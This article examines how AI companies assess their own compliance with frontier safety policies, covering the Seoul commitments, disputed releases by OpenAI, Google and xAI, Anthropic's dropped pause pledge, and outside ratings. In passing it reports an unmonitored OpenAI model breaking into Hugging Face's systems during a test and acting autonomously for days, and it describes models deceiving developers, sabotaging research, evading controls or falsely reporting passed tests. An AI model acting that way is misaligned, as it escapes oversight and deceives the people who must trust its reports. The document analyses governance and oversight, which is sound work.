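# Self-assessment without external verification in frontier AI safety policies

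## What the safety policies promise and who checks them

A frontier safety policy, also called a safety framework, is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these policies cover cyberattacks on critical systems, AI that automates AI research, and AI that helps people build biological or chemical weapons. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to that month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

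In most cases, the company that wrote the policy also tests the model, interprets the results and decides whether it has kept its own rules. This self-assessment need not be dishonest or careless, and the company usually knows its model better than anyone else does. But outsiders who want to know whether a company followed its policy must rely mostly on the company's own account.

### One release, step by step

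Suppose that a company called Larkspur, which does not exist, wants to release a model called Heron. Its policy resembles the real ones.

Larkspur begins by identifying a threat, meaning a plausible path from the model to serious harm. For example, someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology might use Heron to produce a known pathogen. Larkspur's staff decide to include this path in the policy and leave others out. Real companies also use this discretion. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework and dropped it from the second, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in 2025.

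The next part of the policy is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires safeguards. Larkspur writes that Heron crosses the threshold if it gives novices "meaningful" help beyond what they could find without it. OpenAI defines its threshold for High biological capability in nearly the same way, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. OpenAI also has a Critical threshold, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards even during development.

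Larkspur then tests the model by asking sixty novices to plan a laboratory procedure, half of them with Heron and half with only a search engine. It uses a version of Heron that does not refuse dangerous requests, because an attacker might find a way round the refusals. The Heron group gets 46% of the steps right and the other group 35%. Larkspur's policy gives no number for a meaningful gain, so its staff must decide whether 11 points counts. They must also guess how much better Heron would do with more skilled users or better tools. OpenAI concedes in its framework that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

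If Larkspur's staff decided the threshold had been crossed, they would add safeguards: a filter on biological questions, monitoring of suspicious accounts, and tighter protection of the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and could be stolen. If hired testers then got past the filter after nine hours, Larkspur would again decide whether that was good enough.

The decision to release comes last. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Microsoft leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Cohere leaves it to its chief scientist. If Larkspur's executives approve, the company releases Heron with a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. Unless Larkspur has invited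 an outsider to check, it also judges for itself whether it followed its policy, including whether it tested the right version before release and whether the right people signed off.

A company can reach an unwelcome verdict about its own model, as OpenAI did in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal tests and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level, and the need for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's precautions included pausing about two weeks of training, putting its largest training run on hold and adopting monitoring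 that adds roughly 20% to its computing costs.

According to the same report, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring that model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company's good faith is little help when it underestimates its own model. Outsiders also can't easily tell who makes these estimates. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

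### Evaluations, ratings and audits

Outsiders do examine AI companies, in at least three ways that press coverage and company announcements tend to run together. They answer different questions.

In a third-party evaluation, outsiders test a model. OpenAI arranged external assessments of GPT-5 that covered, among other things, its ability to work alone for long periods, to deceive and to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI describes such work as a supplement to the tests under its own framework. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) would work on site, assessing the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring.

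A rating is a score that outsiders give a company, based mostly on what it has published. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates only the policy documents, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also covers areas such as research and governance.

In a compliance audit, an auditor uses non-public information to check whether a company followed its policy. The auditor needs to see test logs, dates, minutes and drafts.

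An evaluator, a rater and an auditor could each find a different problem in the same release of Heron. The evaluator might find that the model helps novices. The rater might give Larkspur a poor score because its policy doesn't define "meaningful." The auditor might discover that Larkspur ran the novice trial two weeks after the release, though its policy required the trial beforehand. The evaluator and the rater could do excellent work without ever learning that the trial was late.

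An evaluation is not an audit just because the evaluator has access to company secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which of their secrets METR could make public. METR saw much more than a rater does, but it was assessing risk, which does not establish whether a company followed its policy, since a company can break its policy without creating much risk or create a lot of risk while following a weak one.

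### The Seoul commitments

Most of the twelve policies exist because companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original companies. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added more companies to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax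 and 01.ai.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text in an unofficial copy. The companies promised to assess risks across a model's life, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They promised to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also promised to assign roles and resources for keeping these commitments, to be publicly transparent about the results within limits of security and commercial secrecy, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

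This text relies on companies to assess themselves. Under paragraph IV, they go ahead with a model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Governments and outside evaluators appear in several places, nearly always with the words "as appropriate". Only paragraph VIII deals with outside checks on compliance. In it, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework, and their adherence to it. A company could fully meet the commitment on adherence by stating that no outsider assesses whether it follows its framework.

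That clause is weak, but it may still have some value because a company that allows no outside involvement has to admit it. Some of the people the government quoted at the time had similarly modest hopes for the commitments. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner, welcomed them but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

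METR counted twelve published policies, one of them (xAI's) still a draft, in the March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). This is the count closest to the deadline by which companies had promised to publish. Ten of the policies came from the original sixteen signatories and two from later ones, Magic and Nvidia. Several companies published shortly before the deadline, including Meta on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February, according to METR's list of policies. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test and concluded that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. It included Meta among the ten even though Meta had published a policy.

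In December 2025, METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed the same twelve companies. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai had published nothing that METR counted as a safety framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

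The text contains no penalty for signatories that break their commitments. In July 2025 a member of the British parliament asked how the government was ensuring that signatories honoured them. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected them to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

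### What the twelve companies wrote about outside checks

METR's December 2025 comparison is the fullest guide to what the policies contain. METR has ties to both the policies and the companies that wrote them. It introduced the idea of such policies and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies give it access to their models. But the comparison consists largely of quotations from the policies, so readers can check whether METR sorted them correctly.

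METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements. It found capability thresholds in nine policies, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. It found accountability in all twelve, up from ten in the March edition, when xAI and Nvidia did not qualify.

METR counts all twelve policies as including accountability, which it defines as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms". It counted what companies wrote that they intended to do and did not investigate whether they did it. Its threshold for inclusion is also low. Nvidia qualifies with a passage about interviews with engineers and internal risk teams that can intervene in development, although the passage mentions no outsiders. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia all count as having accountability even though METR found no capability thresholds in their policies, so it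 is rather unclear what anyone would hold them to.

In the passages that METR collects under accountability, only Anthropic promises that an outsider will check its compliance. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, it promised to commission a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it had adhered to the policy's main procedural commitments. Anthropic specified that the review would cover procedure and not substantive outcomes. In Larkspur's case, such a reviewer would check whether the novice trial took place on time and whether the right people received the report, but not whether 11 points was a meaningful gain. Anthropic would also choose the reviewer, and it did not commit in this clause to publishing the findings.

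OpenAI promised that if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties to test the model "when available and feasible". Its advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion. OpenAI decides when these outside evaluations happen. It relies on employees to raise concerns about breaches of the framework itself, and the company then investigates them.

Google DeepMind wrote that it aims to share information with government authorities if it finds that a model has reached one of its thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A government would hear about the problem only after the company had found it, judged it serious and failed to fix it. At least once a year, the company updates the framework and assesses its own adherence to it, and its corporate governance bodies review the result.

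Microsoft placed its framework under its ordinary corporate governance, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". Internal auditors provide some check, because they can be independent of the team that built a model and can see documents that outside raters never will, but they are still Microsoft's employees. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised an annual external review of whether its framework is adequate, but not of whether the company follows it.

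Some of this wording is already out of date. METR's December 2025 edition was still its latest in June 2026, but Anthropic had revised its policy several times by then. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, three more versions by May, and 3.4 as the current one. In METR's March 2026 list, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and the original Meta and Microsoft documents were still current.

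In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. The new document's wording on outsiders is, if anything, looser. The company "may solicit" input from external experts, and its own legal and compliance reviews are meant to ensure that it follows the framework. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August, with Astra near the Critical threshold, the company announced that it was rewriting the older framework because models were approaching levels that OpenAI had only imagined when writing it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. No replacement seems to have appeared since, and OpenAI classified Astra under the old text in September.

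## Four cases of disputed compliance and changed rules

Between August 2025 and February 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Google each released a model in a way that critics said broke the company's safety policy, and Anthropic removed the best-known promise from its policy. The Midas Project collected all four cases. Gallagher presents them on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and concludes that companies seem to set aside their commitments whenever these conflict with a release. The group campaigns on this subject, so its interpretation of a rule is worth checking against the policy's wording.

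### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did this, but the model was the first to pass all three of its screening tests. In one test, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor had completed 8. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as High as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model met the definition.

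For High cyber capability, a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security, protection against misuse and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model works against what its developers intended, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research, and hacking skills would help it do so from inside the company. The entry has no further condition. In the neighbouring column, on risks, OpenAI wrote that High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, could let a model get round the company's controls.

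OpenAI says the condition in the risk column also limits the safeguards column. In a system card note, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

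That reading has some support. The risk column gives the reason for the safeguards, so one can argue that they aren't needed when that reason doesn't apply. OpenAI can also point to a second table in the framework, which responds to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in some category. That entry would be redundant for cybersecurity if a High rating alone were enough to require the safeguards.

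Still, the critics' reading of the text seems stronger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) that the passage was unambiguous, and according to Gallagher, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion. At least one outsider had read it their way before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, although with the qualifier "probably". The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy among the claims that OpenAI staff can make in a Safeguards Report, which explains why a model's safeguards suffice. This suggests that lack of autonomy was a way of meeting the requirement. If so, OpenAI owed a report and could have made its case there.

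Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy, which it could not rule out either. This objection holds even if OpenAI is right about the wording. The company conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as a benchmark of computer tasks.

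OpenAI's system card contains mixed evidence on the model's autonomy. The model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company. But OpenAI's staff wrote that its performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tested the model for sabotage, warned that its gains might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made for skipping the safeguards.

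OpenAI also cannot easily claim that it had the safeguards anyway. It had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

The argument had legal weight because, since January, California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release seems to have become public since. A coalition of state attorneys general later demanded answers from OpenAI, but about a subsequent security breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

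Outsiders still don't know how OpenAI's staff interpreted the rule before the model was ready to ship. If minutes or drafts from 2025 show that they always took it to require both abilities, the company worded the rule badly but followed it as intended. If that interpretation first appeared when the model was ready to ship, it looks much more like an excuse. The Midas Project argues that a company that finds its rule unclear should clarify it before the release.

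Events in July made the missing test of autonomy look more serious. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that its earlier evaluations had not shown. In the breach of Hugging Face that followed, OpenAI's models reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the misalignment safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was plain. OpenAI partly answers this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The breach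 involved later and stronger models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

### Google and Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

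In its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google commits to evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It had last reported such evaluations in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November. For the new Deep Think, Google published a detailed note on its benchmark methods (Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*), which explains that connection timeouts had kept a rival's score out of one comparison, but Google published no safety results. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who said it "seems nuts" if Google had simply not produced a system card after such a jump.

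When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson said that Google had also run more safety evaluations, which supported the launch. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time with a model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start, and that paying users had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

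Google's first answer is weak even if it is true. The commitment depends on what an updated model can do, and the risk is the same whether a gain comes from new weights or from longer reasoning on the old ones. Skill at visual puzzles is weak evidence of skill with weapons or hacking, but the purpose of the evaluations is to find out whether a general improvement carries over to dangerous abilities. It would also be hard to argue that more than doubling a score is not a material increase.

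The second answer is better. The rule, as Gallagher quotes it, requires Google to evaluate the model and does not mention publishing the results. If the additional evaluations covered the framework's risks and Google finished them before 12 February, it may have fully complied with this rule and failed only to show that it had. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* is mildly reassuring about the model's safety, since it reports safety results consistent with those of Gemini 3 Pro, although the comparison is based on automated tests run during development.

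The case depends on three facts that only Google knows: which model Deep Think was running on, what the additional evaluations tested, and when they took place. Google could disclose these facts without revealing anything dangerous. A date and a list of the risks covered would provide most of the missing information.

### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

xAI had the clearest rule of the four companies, and its release is the hardest to defend. Its draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version of August 2025 contained a number: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of how often a model under pressure contradicts what it answers when asked neutrally. One week later, according to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

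xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. There is something to this. MASK tests the statements a model makes in conversation, and a programmer who wants a function written isn't relying on the model for an honest opinion. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own. A coding agent changes files and runs programs, often with nobody watching each step, and its user depends on its report of what it did. If it says that the tests passed when they failed, that is dishonesty of a directly harmful kind.

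Even if xAI is right about coding models, it had published the limit only a week before and could have included the exception then. That would have looked like a considered judgement about which models the test suits. Because the exception came after a score almost 22 points over the limit, it looks as if xAI made it to release a model it wanted to release.

xAI's number did achieve something that OpenAI's and Google's wording did not, because anybody could compare 71.9 with 50 and see the problem. But the number gives no protection if the company also decides which models it covers. Outsiders don't know who at xAI approved the exception, or whether the company already had the score when it set the limit.

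xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but also describes it as just below the threshold, which only makes sense if it measures dishonesty.) A result one point inside the limit might mean that xAI had worked on honesty until the model qualified, or that it had trained or selected the model to do well on this particular test. The published figure can't distinguish the two. It is also a rather undemanding limit, since a model can pass while lying in nearly half of the cases.

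### Anthropic and the unilateral pause

Anthropic's case is different because the company openly changed its rules, so nobody needs to show that it broke one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised that if a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. People who had helped build the old policy defended the change.

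One of them, Holden Karnofsky, explained that under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a slowdown that would have been commercially devastating while competitors kept building. The result, in words Gallagher quotes, was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

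This argument is more serious than a plea of commercial hardship. Capability tests often give unclear results, like the 11-point gain in the Larkspur example, and somebody has to interpret them. If only a finding of danger could make the company lose its place at the frontier, even conscientious people will ask for one more test, or notice weaknesses in the evidence that they would have overlooked had it pointed the other way. Without an automatic pause, the same people can report that a model is dangerous without putting the company's position at risk. A policy that produces honest warnings might therefore protect the public better than a stricter one under which nobody gives them.

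Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If others are a few months behind, a pause by one company changes who develops a dangerous capability first but doesn't prevent its development. Everyone may be worse off if the company that pauses is more careful than those that continue. On this view, the old promise was a mistake even in terms of safety, because Anthropic would have lost its influence by keeping it and achieved little.

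Critics reply that a promise to pause has value only when pausing would hurt the company that made it. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and suppliers of computing power behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Gallagher treats version 3.0 as confirmation. But she accepts much of Kaplan's diagnosis, writing that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She wants rules that bind every company instead of Anthropic loosening its own.

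Karnofsky's account also supports having someone outside the company assess its models, though he isn't reported to have drawn that conclusion. If the prospect of a pause distorts the company's judgement of its own models, letting someone else make the judgement would address that pressure directly, although it wouldn't answer Kaplan's objection. The other remedy, removing the pause, relieves only part of the pressure, because any safeguard that a "yes" still triggers will cost money and delay releases.

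Nobody outside Anthropic can check Karnofsky's reassurance that the calls were reasonable. He is well placed to know, and he was candid in admitting to the pressure at all. But people under pressure are poor judges of whether it influenced them, and the evidence that would settle the matter (early drafts of capability reports, dissenting comments, tests that staff repeated after an unwelcome result) is internal.

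Another complaint concerns what Anthropic chose to make legally binding. The company had endorsed SB 53, and shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. Since Anthropic's detailed promises were in the voluntary policy, it could drop the pause without changing the document that California requires it to follow. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic's compliance with the thinner document would probably find nothing wrong.

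Anthropic had an understandable reason to separate the two, though that may not have been its motive. A company that puts ambitious promises into a binding document risks penalties that a company with modest promises avoids. Mowshowitz made this point about OpenAI's dispute in February, which he thought amounted to punishing the company for having good commitments and for being honest about not having met them. OpenAI published its own separate governance document three months later.

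### Pause pledges at other companies

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Several of them are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, which may affect how serious they think the changes are. Readers can more easily check whether a pledge has become weaker, because the successive policies are public.

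OpenAI has softened a pledge of this kind without dropping it. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to continue developing a model only if the model's risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself sets. The new version also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

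OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. While its largest training run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place and four days before it confirmed the Critical designation. OpenAI described the interruption as costly. Whether it was the halt that the framework called for depends on whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI was still defining when it already had the model.

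## What outside ratings measure

Few people will compare safety policies line by line, as the disputes over OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules required, but they can consult ratings instead. SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, scores the wording of the policies. AI Lab Watch, a single researcher's project, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also consider what the companies do. The three disagree about some companies, mostly because they measure different things.

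### From a policy's wording to a score

SaferAI uses 65 criteria, which adapt established risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each of these four groups makes up a quarter of the total score, and within a group SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means that the policy doesn't mention a practice and 100% means that the company has implemented it in an exemplary way. However, even a score of 100% would describe only the written policy.

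One of SaferAI's criteria is whether outsiders verify that a company's safeguards against misuse are good enough. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to solicit outside input while developing and conducting its capability and safeguard assessments. This falls short of verification because an expert could comment on the plan for a test and never see the result. SaferAI gave Anthropic 10%, the mark it uses when a company barely acknowledges a practice. OpenAI and G42 got 25%, the highest mark any company received, because they described some outside verification. Their marks were no higher because they did not commit to arranging it, and SaferAI deliberately scores "we may consider" below "we will".

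Anthropic's 10% counted toward a weighted average of its marks for treating risks, which came to 41%. It also scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them and 49% for governance, and the four scores average 34%. The 34% alone does not show how little the policy offered on outside verification of safeguards. All twelve companies scored zero on a related criterion, whether the company promises not to interfere with what outside evaluators find.

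SaferAI has repeated its ratings several times. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024. Part of the drop may come from a change of method, because SaferAI also gave credit for system cards and published research in the first edition. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policy.

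SaferAI's December 2025 paper extended the ratings to all twelve companies with a published policy. Anthropic again came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational, and a low score partly reflects how young the field is. Even so, a company could score 54% by adopting the best existing clause on every criterion.

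The paper is most useful where it identifies specific gaps. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", as Larkspur did. No company stated how often its safeguards could fail and still be good enough, for instance by setting a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

The ranking deserves less confidence. SaferAI's scale has no score between 25% and 50%, and SaferAI concedes that reasonable people could disagree about which of the two a passage deserves. With 65 criteria of equal weight, moving one score from 25% to 50% would change the total by about 0.4 points, so three such disagreements could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. It discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check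 whether G42 was scored too generously.

Policies also change faster than ratings. The 34% applies to the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its index.

### Ratings that look beyond the policy

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Zach Stein-Perlman described his project as a collection of information on what AI companies should do and what they are doing. He listed actions that would make catastrophe less likely and scored seven companies on them. He weighted each action by its current importance for safety and by how much the public evidence revealed about it. Scores varied widely by subject. One company scored 70% for publishing safety research and helping outside researchers. No company scored above 5% for preparing to protect model weights and code from the most capable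 hackers, and five scored zero. Scores for preparing for models that might scheme against their developers ranged from 2% to 8%.

Stein-Perlman also kept a list of companies' promises. He wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* that the list was not connected to the scorecard. He wanted companies to make more promises, including conditional ones. If a measure would be costly and ineffective for one company alone, that company could promise to act once it had assurance that all its rivals would. Such promises would have met much of Anthropic's later objection to pausing alone, provided that the companies could find a way to give each other that assurance.

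SaferAI, crediting AI Lab Watch, reports that xAI's draft policy of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds alongside its placeholders. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the thresholds for cyber capability, and the final policy of August no longer included them. xAI also published no model card with the release, although it had committed to share evaluation results. Exceeding a draft threshold is hard to call a breach, but removing the thresholds left outsiders with none to check the next model against.

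Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the disputes of 2026. He had always asked readers to trust his words more than his numbers, which were largely judgement calls. The project's end also shows that this kind of scrutiny can be fragile when it depends on one person's time.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, has more resources than SaferAI. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, press reports and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in their own areas of expertise, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades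 and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't trace a grade back to a passage, whereas they can with SaferAI's ratings.

The table sets the index's overall grades and its grades for safety frameworks beside SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
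| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | not rated |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | not rated |
| Mistral | F | F | not rated |

SaferAI and the index both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but their findings aren't fully independent, because the index's panel grades frameworks using SaferAI's criteria and evidence. They differ on Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead because Meta describes its threat scenarios more explicitly, while Google often writes that it "may" do something. The index puts Google ahead, and AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The index and AI Lab Watch also count research and other conduct, where Google is stronger.

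Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, though neither had published one. According to the index, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. This may be a fair way to judge how much oversight a company faces, but it means that even the grade for frameworks measures more than what a company has promised.

### How far the ratings reach into company testing

The index comes closest to addressing self-assessment in its area on risk assessment, where reviewers are supposed to grade what companies have done and ignore what they have only promised. One indicator covers experts who test a model before release. Another, on independent review of safety evaluations, covers whether experts verify and criticise the company's own tests. In the Larkspur example, an expert of the first kind would try to get dangerous biological information out of Heron, while one of the second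 kind would examine the data from the novice trial and ask whether Larkspur had been right to dismiss an 11-point gain. The second kind of check is more relevant here, because a company can bring in many outside testers and still be the only one to interpret its most important experiment.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment overall. It ranks OpenAI narrowly first for its broader set of tests and the variety of outsiders it works with. Meta got a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four companies failed. The institute credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but recommends that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta create a way to audit its framework. It also recommends that OpenAI test for the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely, which OpenAI was evidently not always doing.

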